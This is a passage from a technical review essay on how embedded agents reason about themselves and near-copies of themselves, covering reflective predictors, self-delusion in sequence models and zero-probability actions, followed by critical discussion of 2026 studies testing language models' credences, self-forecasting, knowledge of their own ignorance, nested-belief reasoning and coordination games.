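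"Subjective" here means that the agents' beliefs may be false. As with Kalai and Lehrer's players, false beliefs can survive if nobody tests them. Suppose Vane and Squall have no code in common, but each is 90% confident that the other would match a defection in the same round. Both then cooperate forever, so the theorem doesn't show that only agents that are actually similar will cooperate.

A grain of truth is also harder to secure for an embedded agent. Vane is part of its universe, and its actions depend on its prior. If we add a missing universe to the prior, Vane may behave differently, and the universe we added may no longer be the real one. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed in 2025, has this difficulty. It predicts actions and percepts together using ordinary Solomonoff induction, but its own behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses.

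Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions. The first extends reflective oracles to embedded agents. The second is a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes where programs consult that same predictor. Vane can use it to predict Squall while Squall uses it to predict Vane, without an endless chain of simulations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but it can't be an ordinary program, because a second program could run it and contradict its forecasts.

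### Sequence models that mislead themselves

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model which treats its own outputs as evidence will reach false conclusions. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't mention how the expert knew. When the expert opens a box, the model can correctly infer that the prize is in it.

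When the model chooses for itself, it gives each box a probability of 0.5, picks box 1 at random, and updates on the pick as if the expert had made it. It becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the correct credence is still 0.5. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about that box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. A restaurant chatbot might make the same mistake if it made up a dish and then took its own sentence as evidence that the dish was on the menu.

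The mistake can lead to bad decisions as well as bad forecasts. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog is worth −1, and looking inside a box first subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. Looking is worth 0.8 and guessing is worth 0 on average, but the deluded model predicts a payoff of 1 from guessing, so an agent that uses it never looks.

The remedy is to treat observations as evidence and outputs as interventions, meaning actions that tell the model nothing about their supposed causes. Let *θ* be the location of the prize, *a* the chosen box and *o* what the model finds in it. Conditioning on everything gives

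P(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*θ*) × P(*a* | *θ*) × P(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

An intervention leaves out the middle term, which treats the model's choice as if someone who knew *θ* had made it. After picking box 1, the model keeps a credence of 0.5 and learns where the prize is only when it sees what is inside. A model that repeatedly chooses this way is using Thompson sampling.

The two methods give the same forecast if the model has access to everything the expert knew, because the model's choice then adds no information. They also agree if the choice comes first and determines where the prize goes. Applying the remedy therefore requires information about what causes what, which records of actions and results don't always provide. Ortega and colleagues also show that supervised training can teach a network either method, depending on whether the error signals are factual or counterfactual.

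This seems to contradict Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents do update on their own actions. Both can be right, because the correlation between an action and the rest of the world sometimes survives a change in who is choosing and sometimes doesn't. The location of the prize determined the expert's choice but has no influence on the model's. The code that Vane shares with Squall influences both of their moves, including the one Vane is making now. Against a near-copy that matches it 90% of the time, Vane can expect a Brier score of 0.09 if it forecasts a match with probability 0.9. If it treats its move as an intervention and forecasts 0.5, it scores 0.25. (This settles only what Vane should predict after it has moved. A causal decision theorist could accept the forecast of 0.9 and still defect.)

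An embedded agent can fall into the same delusion if all its hypotheses describe experts. Suppose Vane faces new boxes every round, and has credence 0.9 that whoever is choosing knows where the prize is and 0.1 that the chooser is guessing. Its first forecast of a prize is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is far too high because Vane is in fact guessing. The first time it finds a frog instead of a prize, it rules out the expert hypothesis and stops treating its own picks as evidence about the boxes. Giving some credence to the truth about itself therefore eventually cures the delusion, while Ortega and colleagues' method avoids it from the start.

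Their warning seems the more urgent of the two for a model trained mainly on human text and then used to act. The people whose choices make up its training data often knew things that the text doesn't mention, so the model has had little chance to learn how its own choices differ from theirs.

### Actions with probability zero

If Vane had considered only the expert hypothesis, the frog would have had probability zero, and Vane could not have updated on it without dividing by zero. An agent's own actions can cause the same problem before anything surprising happens. To evaluate defection, Vane needs the probability that Squall cooperates given that Vane defects. If Vane is certain that it won't defect, the ratio that defines this probability is zero divided by zero. An agent that chooses predictably and learns to predict itself well will keep getting closer to this certainty.

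Meulemans and colleagues avoid it by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible history and next action a positive probability. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

The ratio is then always defined, but it may not be sensible. Suppose Vane has credence 0.999 in a universe where both programs are sure to cooperate, and 0.001 in one where both flip coins. If Vane cooperates, it expects slightly less than 3. If it defects, only the coin-flipping universe is possible, and Squall cooperates half the time there, so defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. Vane therefore defects, by a margin of less than 0.001, because of a universe that it considered almost certainly false and that we added to keep the ratio defined. If the extra universe had contained near-copies that match 90% of the time, defecting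 would have been worth 1.4 and Vane would have cooperated. Logical inductors have a similar weakness when they divide one tiny price by another.

Rabinowicz mentions another approach, which treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Vane could then have a credence about what Squall will do if Vane defects, even if Vane's credence that it will defect is zero or doesn't exist. This lets Vane evaluate defection, but its credences only have to be coherent, and a credence of 0.9 that Squall would cooperate meets that requirement as well as a credence of 0.1.

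Vane could also gather evidence by defecting at random in one round in a hundred. It would soon have good data on how Squall responds, and the probability of defecting would never reach zero. But Squall doesn't share Vane's random numbers, so on those rounds it would probably cooperate as usual, and Vane would learn that defecting yields 5. The data would show what Squall does when chance makes Vane defect, which is what causal decision theory uses. Random trials can't show what an evidential reasoner needs to know, which is what Squall does when Vane's own reasoning leads it to defect.

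## What tests of language models show about self-knowledge and modelling others

In the formal models, the modeller specifies the agents' credences. A language model has parameters and produces text, so a researcher must decide what counts as its credences before testing what it knows about them.

### Whether a language model has credences

Suppose Vane is a language model. When someone asks it for the probability of rain, it prints 0.7. When someone asks it for a one-word answer to whether it will rain, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. A classifier that reads Vane's internal states gives rain a probability of 0.6, and Vane will pay at most $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains.

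Any of these numbers could be Vane's credence in rain, but each has a drawback. Vane might just be imitating the way forecasters write when it prints a number. The probability of "yes" as the next word depends on how people talk as well as on the weather. The classifier may find information that Vane never uses. The price depends on what Vane wants as well as on what it believes.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) cite four conditions for belief that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein set out in 2025: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to credences, these mean roughly that the numbers should tend to be higher for true claims, obey the rules of probability, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

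Printed probabilities meet the first condition fairly well. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could often estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. Printed probabilities do worse on the second condition. Freedman and Toni report that, in their earlier research, the credences models stated violated basic axioms of probability, and the martingale tests revealed a related incoherence in the data that models generate. An agent can still have credences if they are somewhat incoherent, as a logical inductor's are on any given day. But making credences in rain and no rain sum to 1 takes almost no computation, so limited computing time hardly justifies violating such simple rules.

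We could instead look for credences in what a model does. On Eric Schwitzgebel's "superficialist" view, having a belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Freedman and Toni tested a limited version of this idea. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that rated low, medium or high on each of four attributes. The instructions were to pick whichever would do most for patients over five years, and neither option was better in every respect. The researchers then fitted a formula to each model's choices in 400 such problems:

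log-odds of choosing A = *β*₀ + Σ *β* × (A's level − B's level),

with a separate weight *β* for each attribute. Suppose *β*₀ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. If A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, the log-odds are 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time.

The formula predicted an average of 80.4% of choices on new problems across three subjects and four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each tested with and without reasoning. The attribute that the models named as most important to their choices matched the one that contributed most in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

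The second figure understates the models' self-knowledge. The formula's main attribute is the one that best supports the option it predicts, so when the prediction is wrong, a model that names a point in favour of its actual choice can't match it. If models always name such a point, the match among correctly predicted choices is 0.610/0.804, or about 76%, which still leaves a gap. Reasoning narrowed the gap for three of the models in all three subjects, with GPT-5-nano's match rising from 55% to 75% on policy questions. Ministral's match fell in all three, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict.

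Because the instructions fix the goal, a weight partly reflects a belief about what helps patients. The experiment therefore compares the beliefs a model acts on with its beliefs about those beliefs. In Dorst's terms, it tests whether the model knows C. It doesn't test R, since nobody checked whether the weights were right, and it doesn't ask models how sure they are of their reasons. Agolli's argument also needs a gap between the beliefs an agent acts on and its self-assessment, since it assumes that the self-assessment can lack access to whatever drives the agent's conclusions.

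### Forecasting one's own conclusions

To decide whether thinking about a bet is worthwhile, Vane needs a rough forecast of where the thinking will lead. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make such a forecast, using 196 two-option ethical dilemmas on which a panel of three models had disagreed. Each tested model gave probabilities for the two options both immediately and after reasoning step by step. It also forecast, without reasoning first, the probabilities it would give after reasoning.

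The researchers compared these answers using KL divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting with the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model's reasoned answer gives option A a probability of 0.70, its forecast gives 0.80 and its immediate answer gives 0.95. The divergence from the reasoned answer is 0.04 bits for the forecast and 0.47 bits for the immediate answer. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were.

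If so, the model's immediate answers violated something like Reflection. The parallel is loose because the probabilities involved are those of choosing an action, not credences in a claim.

But a model could get this result by giving less extreme answers. In the example, a forecaster that gave 0.50 for every dilemma would have a divergence of 0.12 bits and beat the immediate answer without any information about the model. Evidence from inside another model, Qwen3-32B, also suggests an explanation other than self-knowledge. When the prompt asked for a forecast, a late layer of the network spread its attention more widely over the text. Copying this attention pattern into the run that answered immediately accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues suggest that the wider attention produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model forecasts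 its conclusion partly by analysing the dilemma more broadly.

They also tested whether models predict themselves better than other models predict them. If self-prediction used only general knowledge, an equally capable outsider should do as well. Across four tasks, models predicted themselves better (*p* = 0.021), but the advantage seems to have been uneven. They do not fully explain the paper's main table, but it appears to list how well each of ten models predicts behaviour, with a separate row for self-prediction. If so, self-prediction scored 69% on forecasts of reasoned conclusions, while the ten models averaged 62%. On recognising which prompt had produced a given answer, self-prediction scored 39% and the ten models averaged 43%.

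Even a large advantage might not involve introspection. If every model answered the dilemma and reported that answer as its forecast, each would predict itself best, because it resembles itself more than it resembles the others. To be convincing evidence of introspection, a model's forecast has to be more accurate than both its own immediate answer and another model's forecast from the same prompt. The published results show that GPT-5.2's forecasts are more accurate than its immediate answers, but they show an advantage over other models' forecasts only on average over models and tasks.

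In a third experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to particular questions with particular words, then asked it what its first word would be. It learned to answer correctly without training on questions about itself. However, the researchers restricted its output to the 50 words they had trained it to use, so a model that had merely learned to associate each question with its word would probably have passed.

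These experiments measure something like an expected future credence, which leaves out most of what Vane needs to know about its own reasoning. Averaging ten reasoned answers hides how much the conclusions vary from one run to the next, so the forecasts don't cover the separate branches of the tree. The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so nobody can tell whether a predicted change of mind would be an improvement.

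*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sets a much higher standard, counting introspection as complete only if a system can simulate its own operation from a full description of itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, the general result behind quining programs, guarantees that programs that can do this exist. The paper finds no evidence that current language models do it, and calls what the models can do "quasi-introspection". The standard suits the paper's subject, systems that rewrite themselves, but it is too demanding for forecasting, where Vane wants an estimate that takes less time than the reasoning itself.

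### Recognising one's own ignorance

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) compares how well models understand what they know and what others know. Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people on a text game with two teams of two. Players watch objects go into containers, but see only what happens while they are in the room. At the end of each scene, one player has to name what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns their team a point. Before that, the model being tested can give up half a point to ask another player what is in a container or to tell them, or it can pass.

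In one scene, the model sees an apple go into a box and then leaves while the others stay. If the model is the one who must answer, it should ask its teammate, because someone may have moved the apple. If it had stayed in the room, it should pass. In the matching test about a teammate, the model should tell the teammate about a change they missed, and pass if they saw everything. A model that always passes scores 50% on either test.

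The table gives average scores for capable models that had to answer without reasoning first. The first two columns cover seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the last column covers six of them.

| | Ordinary game | Game with a list of who knows what | Direct yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own knowledge** | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| **Teammate's knowledge** | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

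Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on their own knowledge in the ordinary game. In the logic of knowledge, this looks like a failure of negative introspection, in which the player doesn't know what is in the box and doesn't know that it doesn't know.

A more charitable explanation is that the models may have known they were unsure but passed because the apple was probably where it had been. Asking leaves the team with half a point for certain. If the model thinks there is a probability *q* that someone moved the apple, passing is worth 1 − *q*, so asking is better only when *q* is above one half. Two of Ackerman's controls count against this explanation. Six of the seven models scored 100% once they saw a list stating that their information might be out of date, although the points were the same. And when he asked the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container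 held, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right only 52.5% of the time.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tests also differ in what the story describes. The story describes the change that a mistaken teammate missed, but when the model itself might be wrong, it has to consider events that the story doesn't mention. Readers normally assume that a narrator would mention anything important. The gap between 53.2% and 89.3% may therefore partly reflect this difference, and not only the difference between self and other. To separate the two, we would need scenes in which the *teammate* might have missed something that the model didn't see either. The people in the study did about equally well on all the tests, so the rules are at least clear enough to follow.

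The models did not always model others well. When a teammate had left the room but still had a true belief, they often paid to tell it what it already believed, and they scored only 64.3% on distinguishing true beliefs from false ones. But at least the models that did well seem to have been tracking beliefs, since adding more changes of belief to a scene lowered their scores, while adding irrelevant events had little effect.

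When the models reasoned before answering, much of the difference disappeared. The best were almost perfect at modelling others, and several recent ones also matched the human players at modelling their own knowledge. In their reasoning, the models often wrote out who had seen what, the same information the list supplied. The weakness therefore applies to models that answer immediately, and a model that can write notes to itself may not have it.

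The game tests only one order of knowledge, and only whether that knowledge is present or absent. It doesn't collect probability estimates, so it can't distinguish near certainty from complete uncertainty. The newest models in the study were from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, and the results may not apply to their successors.

### Counting the layers in a nested belief

Researchers usually test reasoning about nested beliefs by adding layers to a question, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of layers is a poor measure of difficulty. If everyone watched together as the cake went into the fridge, the answer is "the fridge" however many names the question contains. In formal terms, the cake's location is common knowledge, so beliefs about it agree at every order.

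They propose counting the distinct events that determine each layer, a number they call the effective order. Suppose Amy and Ben watch the cake go into the fridge, Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to a cupboard. Moving the cake determines where Amy thinks it is, while putting it in the fridge determines where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, so the question about Ben has an effective order of two. If Ben had stayed, the move would have determined both layers, and the effective order would have been one.

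By this measure, existing tests are much easier than their labels suggest. In Hi-ToM, a well-known set of stories, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is either the same as the answer to a question with fewer layers or the object's real location.

You et al. wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly without reasoning first.

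| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| **Average** | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

These scores were low partly because the models were tested with reasoning switched off. With it on, the average rose to about 60% at the fourth order and 58% at the fifth. People also did badly, with about 9% correct at those two orders combined, although they had only three stories and could not reread them.

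In two smaller models that the researchers could inspect, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers to fourth-order questions and 50% of Qwen3-32B's were correct answers to a shallower question. For example, a model that should work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks may stop at what Amy thinks Ben thinks. This resembles a level-*k* player that reasons fewer steps than the game requires, except that here the question specifies the number of steps.

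The researchers also had a model turn the story into a list of who saw what and who saw them see it, and had an ordinary program answer the questions from the list. With reasoning switched on, this raised the scores to 83% and 86%. On a sample of 90 questions, replacing the model's list with a correct one raised the score from 73% to 100%, so all the errors in that sample came from the list. Following the nested beliefs is easy once the information is in the right form, much as computing a belief hierarchy from a finite type space is mechanical.

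Effective order is a better measure than the number of layers, but it still counts events in a story rather than steps in reasoning. Two of the models did slightly better at the fifth order than at the fourth, which illustrates the problem. The deepest layer in these questions depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right. The stories also contain only definite beliefs, so they don't test whether a model can be 0.7 confident that Squall's credence in rain is 0.8.

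### Puzzles with partial views

Some puzzles concern what agents can know, rather than just believe, from what they hear others say. In the muddy children puzzle, each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Suppose there are two children, both muddy, and their father announces that at least one of them is. He then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. In the first round, neither knows. If either had been clean, the other would have known at once, so in the second round both know they are muddy.

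In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave models 1,400 puzzles of this kind, each with ten agents. Some used the familiar story or one of two other classics, and others used new settings, such as gymnasts who know which of the others reached a final. In half of the puzzles, everyone sees everyone else. If the announcement is that at least *q* children are muddy, and *k* of them are, the muddy children know that they are muddy in round *k* − *q* + 1, so a model can find the answer by counting. In the other half, each agent sees only a random selection of the others, and no such formula exists, so the solver has to list the possible worlds and remove those that conflict with each round's answers.

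Each model played one agent and had to answer in the first round where that agent could work out its own status. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most of the "yes" and "no" cases and rarely confuses them.

| Model | Full view, classic story | Full view, new story | Partial view, classic story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
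| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **GPT-5** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference when everyone could see everyone else, so these models had not simply memorised the wording. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a familiar structure and apply its solution, which fails when not everyone can see everyone else.

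That may be right, but the researchers acknowledge that the partial-view puzzles also take more work. The announcement is always "at least 8 of 10", which leaves only 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 possible worlds, but the solver must check what each agent would know in each world, then repeat the check after every round. A model could understand the method and still make a mistake in carrying it out. Partial-view puzzles with three or four agents would help to separate the two explanations, since they would be just as unfamiliar but much shorter.

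The scoring also treats "I don't know" as always wrong, because it follows the logic of knowledge, which ignores the time that reasoning takes. But "I don't know" may be an honest answer from a reasoner that hasn't finished the calculation. A low score could therefore come from false conclusions or from admitted ignorance, which are very different faults in a program that has to decide when to keep thinking.

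The paper leaves five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, out of its main analysis because they scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing gives 50%. Every model had to answer on the first line and explain afterwards, which handicaps any model that doesn't reason before it starts writing. These scores therefore don't show that such models can't solve the puzzle. The four models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones might do better with partial views.

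These puzzles come closest to the standard model of possible worlds, information cells and public announcements. The players never lie, learn anything in private or hold false beliefs, and the puzzles involve no probabilities.

### Choosing the same word

In all these tests, the other agents are characters in a text, and their behaviour doesn't depend on what the model does. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, instead had two copies of a model play a coordination game. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same word without communicating.

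The best choice is supposed to depend on which players know the other's profession. If both know, both should choose "stitches", which suits both professions. If only the tailor knows, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring and the tailor can work this out. If neither knows, both should choose "bicycle", which is equally unrelated to both professions. The instructions also tell each player what the other knows about this arrangement.

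Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the other 13 models did so in 20–30% of games in the second version, usually because the player with more information did not account for what the other didn't know. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games even when prompted to think about the other player, and almost never without that prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

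The game has four equilibria, one for each word, and knowing what the other player knows isn't enough to pick one. The players also need to find the same word obvious. "Bicycle" stands out as the odd one, but "stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", so someone could reasonably choose it instead. Rocca and colleagues didn't test human players, so their results don't show which word people would choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored best, also wrote the ten scenarios, so its own associations determined the expected words. This may partly explain its score, and some of the other models' failures may only reflect different associations.

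Pairing each model with a copy of itself also makes matching easier, because two copies can match by following their shared habits without representing each other's beliefs, just as near-copies can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairing different models would remove much of this advantage. Each pair chooses only once, so the experiment can't show whether a model would revise its view of its partner after a mismatch, as an agent in an interactive POMDP would.
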